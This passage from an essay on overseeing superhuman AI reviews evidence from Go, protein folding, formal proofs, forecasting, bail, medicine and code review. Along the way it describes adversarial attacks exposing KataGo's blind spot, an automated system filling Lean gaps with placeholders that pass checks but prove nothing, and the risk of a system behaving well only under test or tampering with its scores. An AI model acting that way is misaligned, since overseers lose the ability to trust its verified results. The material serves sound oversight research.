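An AI that outperforms people in a domain can therefore still be worse than them at part of it. KataGo is far better than people at Go overall, but an amateur judges these rings better than KataGo does. The result also supports Christiano's view that people can usually confirm a flaw once someone points it out. However, finding this flaw took a program trained for the purpose, with extensive access to KataGo's network.

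Repairing the weakness proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. Extra training on ring positions made KataGo immune to the original attacker, but the attacker won 92% of its games after further training of its own. The researchers then put another version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program, beat it 81% of the time, though less often when the program searched further ahead. A program with a different network design also lost to ring attacks. Overseers who fix a flaw therefore need to use new attackers to search for others, including variants of the one they fixed. Go is one of the easier fields in which to do this, because an attacker can only make legal moves.

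### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested methods for predicting these shapes. Every two years the organisers release the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured or will soon measure but have not published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements.

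In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on the main measure used in CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures. The score is roughly the percentage of a protein's parts that a method places close to their true positions, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold does not explain in terms of physics why a protein folds as it does, so biologists can't assess its reasons as they would a colleague's. They check its predictions instead, and after enough checks they can judge how reliable the system is.

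This test is strong because nobody can look up the answers and the measurements don't depend on any expert's opinion of the method. It is also slow and expensive. Measuring one structure can take months or years, although CASP uses measurements that laboratories were making anyway.

Checking a protein's shape can be much easier than finding it. The biologist Andrei Lupas, an assessor in the 2020 protein-structure prediction contest, had X-ray data on a protein whose shape his group had failed to work out for about ten years. Starting from AlphaFold's prediction, they solved it in about half an hour, because their data was enough to confirm the right shape, though not to find it.

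DeepMind has released AlphaFold's predicted structures for some 200 million proteins, most of which laboratories will never measure. For these, biologists rely on AlphaFold's record and on the confidence score it gives to each part of a prediction. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with X-ray data and found that some parts with very high confidence scores were still wrong. They recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses and measuring a structure when its details matter.

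### What a proof assistant certifies

Mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory, and a computer can do much of the work. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. This checking requires no insight, and the result does not depend on the author's ability or honesty. Theorems about interactive proofs assume this kind of weak but reliable checker.

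Putting a difficult proof into a form that a computer can check used to take enormous effort. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to check every step by computer.

Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Fermat's last theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If somebody forgot to write "positive" in the formal version, an AI could disprove it in one line, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would correctly accept this disproof of the formal version, but Fermat's last theorem would still be true.

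People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it depends on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but it takes expertise. Park describes two attempts to formalise the disproof of Erdős's 1946 conjecture. In one, Lean's library lacked the necessary number theory, and the automated system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. In the other, the team completed the formal proof only by assuming the two deepest results it relied on. A careful reader would see those assumptions in the theorem's statement, but would have to look through the definitions to find the placeholders.

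Park proposes requiring AI systems that do consequential reasoning to state their decisive claims in a form that machines can check. This would help with the mathematical parts of the dam plan, such as whether any gate setting exceeds a safe limit. Park acknowledges that a valid proof can still start from false premises or answer a badly specified question.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal AI system had proved that such a flow can break down, and linked to a paper and a Lean version of the proof. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*,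 roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem together and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model, which Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem* identifies as GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

A small omission from the formal statement could make this problem trivial. Consider a flow whose velocity at the point (x, y, z) and time t is

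(x, y, −2z) / (1 − t).

In one flow, fluid streams in along the vertical axis and out to the sides, faster and faster, until its speed becomes infinite at t = 1. With a suitable pressure, this flow satisfies the equations exactly. It does not answer the prize question, which requires finite energy, because the fluid moves faster the further it is from the centre, so the flow has infinite energy from the start. If the formal statement left out the finite-energy requirement, this flow would prove it in a few lines, and Lean would accept the proof. OpenAI describes a different flow, a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite. Independent mathematicians still need to confirm that the Lean statement includes the finite-energy requirement and every other condition.

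Reporters disagreed on the day of the announcement about how much to believe. Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), treated the matter as settled. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted OpenAI's press call with the Lean proofs that rival mathematicians had published for their own work. Someone who has the Lean files can run the kernel on their own computer and read the theorem statement, or ask a mathematician they trust to read it, instead of deciding which reporter to trust.

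Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. The Clay Institute had not accepted the result when OpenAI announced it. The institute's rules require publication and then at least two years of scrutiny before it awards a prize. OpenAI has said it will not claim the money.

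This is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it may appear. Two weeks is a short time to digest 166 pages of hard mathematics, and a paper can be difficult because it is badly written. Mathematicians published a version of the Erdős disproof in human terms on the day it was announced. Nobody yet knows whether the Navier–Stokes proof contains ideas that people cannot grasp or only ideas that nobody has explained well.

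The episode is better evidence against premise 4, that oversight requires assessing decisions on their merits. Mathematicians can have good grounds to accept the theorem without understanding why it is true, though they lose something by not understanding it. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was working on related problems, told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could produce new tools for understanding fluids, and so better models of turbulence and lift. An engineer who wants those tools needs to know why the theorem is true, but an official who only has to decide whether to rely on it may not.

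On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Leike estimated that reviewing a machine-learning paper takes 12 hours. At that rate, one person working full time would need more than four years to review all the manuscripts, and mathematical proofs usually take longer. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, specialists can concentrate on the statement. The other manuscripts need traditional review, so for now their readers mostly have to rely on the model's record.

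Reviewers also need to know enough mathematics to notice a missing condition. Osano points out that calculators did not destroy numeracy, partly because they could do only arithmetic and students still had to practise everything else. Generative AI can attempt every part of a problem, including the parts that would have taught students to check its work.

### Errors in expert answer keys

When no formal proof is available, researchers usually test an AI's mathematics against answers supplied by experts. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, mathematicians wrote problems that each have a definite answer, which a computer can compare with the AI's. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

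Errors in a test's answer key limit what the test can measure. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that solves every problem correctly will score only 90%. Once an AI is better than the people who wrote the key, a higher score may partly reflect agreement with their errors. Examiners can discover this only by rechecking problems where a strong system disagrees with the key.

The experiments with human judges also relied on expert answers, though mostly to much easier questions. Errors in an answer key would matter more if researchers extended those experiments to questions at the limit of human ability.

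### Forecasting

Forecasts are scored against what happens, so no expert needs to know the answer in advance. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that occurred scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

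An AI system has won a Metaculus Cup, a tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus. The win is useful evidence of forecasting skill, but luck has a large effect on scores. Suppose each event in a series of questions has a 90% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 90% will have an average Brier score of 0.09, and one who always says 80% will average 0.10, where lower is better. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, only after about 144 independent questions. Overseers should therefore give more weight to results over several tournaments than to a single win.

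The score measures the source rather than any single forecast. If the planner gives a 5% chance of flooding and the valley floods, the estimate may have been wrong or the official may have been unlucky. A reader can also examine the reasons given for a forecast, but plausible reasons don't show that the probability is right.

This test mostly can't be applied to long-range forecasts. If an AI predicts how a dam will affect the coast in forty years, people will have to decide whether to build the dam decades before anyone can check the prediction. A good record on one-month forecasts is some evidence that the AI's long-range forecasts are reliable, but the two may require different skills. One-month forecasts can rely on most things staying the same, which is a poor assumption over forty years.

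Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. Suppose the planner estimates a 2% chance of flooding under its own plan and 6% under the old rule of thumb. The official can follow only one of them, so she never finds out what would have happened under the other. Researchers could run a trial if they could randomly assign plans to hundreds of similar rivers, but many important decisions happen only once.

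### Strategy and policy advice

Several of these difficulties combine in military strategy. Simpson expects AI advisers to give commanders plans that look wasteful or dangerous but work, as AlphaGo's 37th move did. In his example, an AI recommends sending a tank into a town, where tanks are vulnerable and commanders would normally send infantry. The AI may have inferred that there are almost no enemy soldiers nearby and that the tank is fast enough to take a bridge before the enemy can fortify it, but the commander might never learn this.

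She could understand that reason if the AI gave it to her, so the example partly concerns opacity rather than a gap in competence. Simpson argues that a commander given a plan that contradicts accepted military principles can judge it only by the AI's general reliability.

Reliability is hard to measure in war. Exercises help, but as Simpson notes, an army in training does not face its real enemy, and real enemies adapt. He describes simulated air combat in which an AI beat a human pilot 5–0, partly by flying straight at its opponent to shoot, a manoeuvre too dangerous for pilots to practise. He says that how well such results predict real combat is a separate question. A commander who tests a plan by carrying it out may lose soldiers' lives, and will not learn how an alternative plan would have gone.

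Simpson concludes that responsibility moves from the commander to the institutions that tested and authorised the system. A commander who used it as instructed would not be to blame for a bad result, even if its advice had been unsurprising. This fits the tracing condition, under which somebody must understand a system's capabilities and effects but not necessarily each decision. However, Simpson's conclusion assumes that the institution can find out how reliable the system is. If the only tests are exercises, the people who approve the system have no more evidence than the commander, although they have more time.

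Advice on public policy is similar, except that people also disagree about what counts as success. If a government follows an AI's economic plan and incomes rise by 2%, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and opponents may object to whose incomes rose. Some claims behind the plan, such as a forecast of next quarter's tax revenue, can be tested separately, but no comparable test can show whether the plan was the best choice.

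### Comparing the tests

The fields run roughly from the strongest tests to the weakest.

| Field | What settles the question | How soon | Cost of the test | What people can assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | The rules of the game | Hours | Very low, but much higher when searching for hidden weaknesses | The result, the source and some of the reasons |
| Mathematics with a formal proof | A proof checker, once people have confirmed the statement | Hours, once the formal proof exists | Low for the computer, and expert time to read the statement | The result, and the reasons if somebody can explain the proof |
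| Short-range forecasts | Events | Weeks or months | Low, but many questions are needed | The source |
| Protein structure | Laboratory measurements | Months or years | High | The result and the source |
| Mathematics without a formal proof | Specialists who read the proof | Months or years | High | The reasons, as far as specialists can follow them |
| Long-range and conditional forecasts | Events, but only for the option people choose | Years, decades or never | Low to score, but too late to help | Some of the reasons, and the source only by analogy |
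| Military strategy and public policy | One outcome, with no comparison | Months to decades | Possibly very high, including lives | The aims, some of the reasons and a few separate predictions |

AI systems have demonstrated superhuman performance mostly in the fields in the upper half of the table, partly because results in those fields can be scored reliably. Developers can train a system on millions of games because the rules determine the result of each one. Without a good way to score strategies, nobody could show that an AI was better than every human strategist. The fields where people successfully oversee superhuman systems are therefore an unrepresentative sample, and success in them is not enough to show that oversight would work in other fields.

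If an AI were superhuman at nearly everything, people could check its proofs and short-range forecasts very thoroughly but would have little idea whether its military advice was good. Its successes in the fields people could check would be evidence of general ability, and so some reason to take its strategic advice seriously. They would be much weaker evidence that it had no hidden weakness, since KataGo, a superhuman Go program, had one in Go itself. They also wouldn't show whether the AI was giving its best advice in fields where nobody could tell.

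The most practical response is to move as much of each decision as possible into the upper rows of the table. The river official could require the planner to supply a formal proof that every gate setting stays within its limits, along with weekly forecasts that can be scored against gauge readings. She could have another system search for storms in which the plan fails. That would leave a smaller set of claims, about rare floods, distant effects and whether it is fair to sacrifice the farms, which she would still have to judge herself or take on trust. The tests in the upper rows would protect her only while the planner could not alter the gauges, the proof checker or the scores.

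## What happens when people oversee a more accurate system

The river official can still overrule the planner on any part of the dam plan that she can't turn into claims she can test. If the planner is right more often than she is, doing so may make the valley less safe. Courts, hospitals and software companies already have records of people in her position.

### When overruling improves accuracy

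A short calculation, which is the author's own and comes from no published study, gives the condition under which overruling helps. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether to open a gate tonight, and is right with probability a. The official overrules a share s of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Overruling a wrong answer always gives the right one, because there are only two, so the final accuracy is

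a(1 − f) + (1 − a)s.

This is higher than a only if

s/f > a/(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right, so the more accurate the AI is, the better the overseer has to be at telling its errors from its successes.

Suppose an overseer overrules half of the AI's wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, so she is 25 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. Her oversight raises accuracy only if that ratio exceeds the odds that the AI is right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1, and she raises accuracy to 95.6%. If it is right 99% of the time, the odds are 99 to 1, and she lowers accuracy to about 97.5%. In 10,000 decisions by the better system, she would correct 50 errors and introduce 198. Even if she caught all 100 of the AI's errors, accuracy would be only 98.02%, because she would still overrule 198 right answers.

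These figures treat all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed error costs k times as much as a needless overruling, oversight reduces the total cost when

s/f > a/(k(1 − a)).

With the 99% system, the same official breaks even when k is about 4. If a needless refusal costs the ferry a day's trade and a missed error floods a street, k could be in the hundreds, and her oversight would be clearly worthwhile. But wrongly overruling the system can also be the worse mistake, as when she cancels an evacuation that the planner was right to order. Then k is below 1, and she has to be even better at telling the system's wrong decisions from its right ones.

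She could also review only the decisions about which the system is least certain. Suppose the 99% system flags the least certain 4% of cases and is right in 85% of them. If she reviews only those, with the same s and f, overall accuracy rises to about 99.2%. But she would miss every error the system made with confidence, like KataGo's errors when it lost its rings of stones.

### People and AI working together

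*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

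Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference. The set-up was the same in both, and the AI was equally accurate.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was right on 73% of the hotel reviews, so people could improve on its accuracy only if they were more than 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. Accuracy fell, so they were not. On the birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors to reach 90% accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it.

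That lends some support to premise 1, which ties the ability to judge a decision to the ability to make it. The support is indirect because participants saw the AI's answer, and sometimes a description of its accuracy on similar cases, but not an argument whose steps they could check. Across all the experiments, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

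There was also a lot of variation around the averages, much of which Vaccaro and colleagues could not explain. The AI systems date from before mid-2023, and many participants were students or online workers doing short tasks. Comparing a team with the better of its two members is slightly unfair to the team when the two are close, since luck helps decide which one scores higher. But luck is unlikely to explain the size of the loss when the AI was clearly better.

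### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

American judges often have to decide whether to release a defendant until trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The data cover one US city from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

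Judges' decisions to release or detain defendants are hard to evaluate because only some of their mistakes are visible. If a judge releases someone who then misses a court date, the mistake is visible, but nobody finds out if she detains someone who would have behaved well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared the rate of misconduct among the defendants each judge released with an estimate of what that rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of people.

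Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. When overrides are random, s equals f, and accuracy falls if the AI is right more than half the time. The other 10% beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges used more of the relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events.

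So a capable overseer can improve on a better-than-average machine, roughly for the reason Lange gives, because she has information the machine did not use. A court would need years of records to identify such judges. It would also need to accept the algorithm's definition of a mistake. A judge who releases a single mother knowing that she may miss a hearing could be making a sound decision, even though a missed hearing would count against the judge in the misconduct rate.

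Stronger incentives do not seem to solve the problem. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge, for instance by giving a judge who followed the advice some protection from blame if the release goes badly. If so, an overseer's agreement may depend more on who would be blamed than on the merits of the case.

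### Doctors with diagnostic models

Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed patients from written case histories. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual reference works. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so access to a more accurate system improved the doctors' scores very little. However, the doctors had not been trained to use GPT-4, and someone had already selected and written up the relevant facts, which is much of the work of diagnosing a real patient.

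Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays and found that the predictions did not improve diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own readings. They also treated the two opinions as independent, although both came largely from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

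A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women divided the work differently. Breast-cancer screening in Sweden normally requires two radiologists to read every scan. In the trial, an AI scored each scan for risk, then two radiologists read the high-risk scans and one read the rest. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with the AI found 29% more cancers than the standard method and cut the number of readings by 44%, with a similar rate of false alarms. The radiologists were highly skilled, so the trial did not test whether weak overseers can supervise a far stronger system. But it suggests that an AI can make human judgement more useful by directing it to the cases that need it, as in the calculation with flagged cases.

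### More code than people can read

AI companies and their customers now rely on AI to write much of their software, including the software used in AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight of this work as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and what it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and can help check the work. It could also widen the gap, by producing more work to review and leaving people with less first-hand knowledge of it.

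He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. Pull requests are changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. The company reached the target after ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

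| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers were still paying attention. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the 89% in the table also held in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

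Despite this, developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and those who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. Perhaps human review had been catching few serious errors, or the AI reviewers caught them instead, or the damage has yet to appear.

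In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed public AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with three quarters ending in June 2026. Excluding accounts that automatically submit huge numbers of changes, the share of changes reviewed by a human held up well. It stayed at around 80% where there was no sign of AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower where there was. For the high-volume accounts, the share fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

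Comments per line fell much further, to 36% of the 2024 rate for changes made with AI and 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor began submitting 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code. The estimate is rough because the figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, but it matches what He and colleagues saw inside one company.

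Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm overseers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. Both sets of data fit that view, because a reviewer who approves a change without comment may be able to understand it but have forty others waiting. These findings therefore concern the gap in volume and are no evidence for premise 2, which is about reasons that people cannot grasp or weigh.

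Developers disagree about how to respond. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company in the first camp, forbids human review of code in its instructions to its AI agents.

### Research that experts could still reject

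If the difficulty of the work, rather than its volume, were already the problem, experts with plenty of time should also struggle. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to answer the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. One or more of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's version as they would a conference submission.

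The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising ideas after small tests and presented weak negative results as findings. One reviewer called it a "huge leap" to conclude from a few failed attempts that no method could work.

The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections. The human experts knew which flaws mattered, but the AI reviews listed the fatal flaws among dozens of minor ones, and the agents responded to all of them in much the same way, mostly by adding caveats. In Premise 1, grasping a reason and weighing it count as a single ability, but here the AI systems were much better at grasping reasons than at weighing them.

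Kirgis and colleagues suggest that judging AI research may be easier than producing it, since the AI reviewers reliably rejected papers that deserved it. They also note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The same applies to some extent to the people, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had answered the questions in their own way. The study also covered only two papers. It is good evidence that specialists who have spent months on a question can still assess an AI's work on it, at least when the work is worse than their own.

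### Testing whether people understand what they approve

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and they propose a comprehension audit to test whether people understood what they approved. Independent experts choose and study a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, like a thesis defence. The team may use AI to find and display the work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person has to show that they understood it when they approved it.

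The audit asks for different depths of understanding:

- People must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does, and why they made the decisions they did.
- They must be familiar with the main findings and the analysis behind them.
- They do not have to explain the internal workings of the AI model or the root causes of its behaviour, beyond what experts in the industry generally understand.

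If the team fails, it must pause work on the contribution, and the company must hold back any release that depends on the contribution until they can show that they understand it. A whole unit can lose its right to release anything after repeated failures.

Auditing only a sample keeps the workload manageable. If people fail to understand a quarter of all contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If they fail to understand only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. No laboratory has tried the scheme. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's.

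The exemption for the model's internals is sensible, because without it everyone would fail. But it greatly limits the audit, since a team could explain every line of its training code and still have no idea why the resulting model deceives people. The audit protects understanding of how people build a system, while the argument about superhuman AI is mainly about the decisions the system then makes. The standard could also weaken, since it depends on what the industry generally understands.

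The audit nearly makes premise 4 a rule for everything outside the exemption. If an AI designed a training method that no human could follow, the team would fail the audit and have to stop the work, however well the method performed in tests. Bodkin and colleagues accept this, and would relax the requirement for human oversight only if somebody made a strong case that AI could keep AI research safe without it.

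### How reliance on AI affects the ability to check it

An audit can reveal that people no longer understand their work, but by then they may have lost the means to catch up. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

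Programmers who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test, compared with 67% for those without one (InfoQ, 2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. The groups that mostly let it write or repair the code averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz, while those that asked for explanations or put only conceptual questions to it averaged between 65% and 86%. People chose their own approach, so the higher-scoring groups may simply have included more curious developers, and each group was small. Still, the result gives employers a reason to consider how staff use AI as well as whether they use it.

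The trial lasted about an hour and measured whether people learned something new, not whether they lost a skill they already had. The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancer. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for part of the fall.

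A modest loss of skill can make oversight useless. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and its overseer overrules 2% of its right answers. She has to catch more than 38% of its errors to improve on its accuracy, so if her catch rate slips from 50% to 38%, the benefit disappears. The threshold also rises as the AI improves, reaching 65% when the AI is right 97% of the time, so she would need to become more skilled while getting less practice.

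### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends;
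- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Another article obliges the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Nothing on this list requires the overseer to understand the reasons for each decision. Article 14 requires about the same understanding of capabilities and effects as the tracing condition, so the river official could probably satisfy Article 14 without following the dam plan, if she could read the planner's output and overrule it. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act is vague about how much understanding it requires. The Act also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch, so the bail judges whose overrides were no better than random might have satisfied it too.

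A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement to assess the result suits tasks in which a person can compare two photographs.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, for example in hiring or policing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

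### Whether to require comprehension

A law could go further than Article 14 and forbid people to approve any decision they do not understand. Suppose the planner produces 95 good plans and five bad ones, and the official understands 60% of the good ones. The rule would make her reject the other 38 good plans. Under the overruling condition, even if the rule led her to catch all five bad plans, it would be worth having only if a bad plan did more than 7.6 times as much harm as rejecting a good one (38/5). If she caught only half of the bad plans, this threshold would double. If the planner improved until only one plan in 100 was bad, the threshold would rise to about 40, assuming she caught that one.

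Requiring people to understand a plan before they approve it makes most sense for rare, irreversible decisions where they have something safe to fall back on. When emptying a reservoir behind an old earth dam, for example, a bad plan could easily be a thousand times worse than a refusal, provided that the old rule of thumb is a tolerable substitute. The requirement would almost certainly do more harm than good for decisions about the depth of a ferry channel.

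The calculation probably understates the value of understanding, because it takes the AI's accuracy as given. Accuracy measured in past seasons may not hold when a river freezes, or if the system behaves well only when it recognises a test. An official who understands why a plan ought to work has some chance of noticing that its assumptions no longer hold before a failure shows up in the record, while someone who relies on the record alone has to wait for the failure. This is the best reason to want overseers to understand plans, even when they would do better on average by deferring to the AI.

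However, a legal requirement can make people appear to understand a system when they don't. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies require of them, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. A rule that made the official certify her understanding of thirty dams could put her in that position. In a comprehension audit, somebody at least examines her instead of taking her word for it, and Bodkin and colleagues want companies to protect staff who fail from punishment.

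Green proposes that agencies show that people can carry out a form of oversight before relying on it. In the terms used here, that means measuring s and f. To estimate s, an authority can mix deliberately bad plans in with the planner's real ones and count how many the official catches. Chan and colleagues propose a similar test in which AI companies direct an AI to sabotage research and see whether their safeguards detect it. They also suggest checking what review each known defect had received.

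Estimating f is harder. Nobody learns whether a plan the official refuses would have worked, just as nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. She could test herself on past flood seasons, for which engineers can work out with some confidence which plans would have kept the valley dry. She would then learn how often she rejects good plans of a kind people already know how to recognise. She would probably reject a larger share of the good plans that no hydrologist could have thought of, which are the plans the authority wanted the planner to produce.
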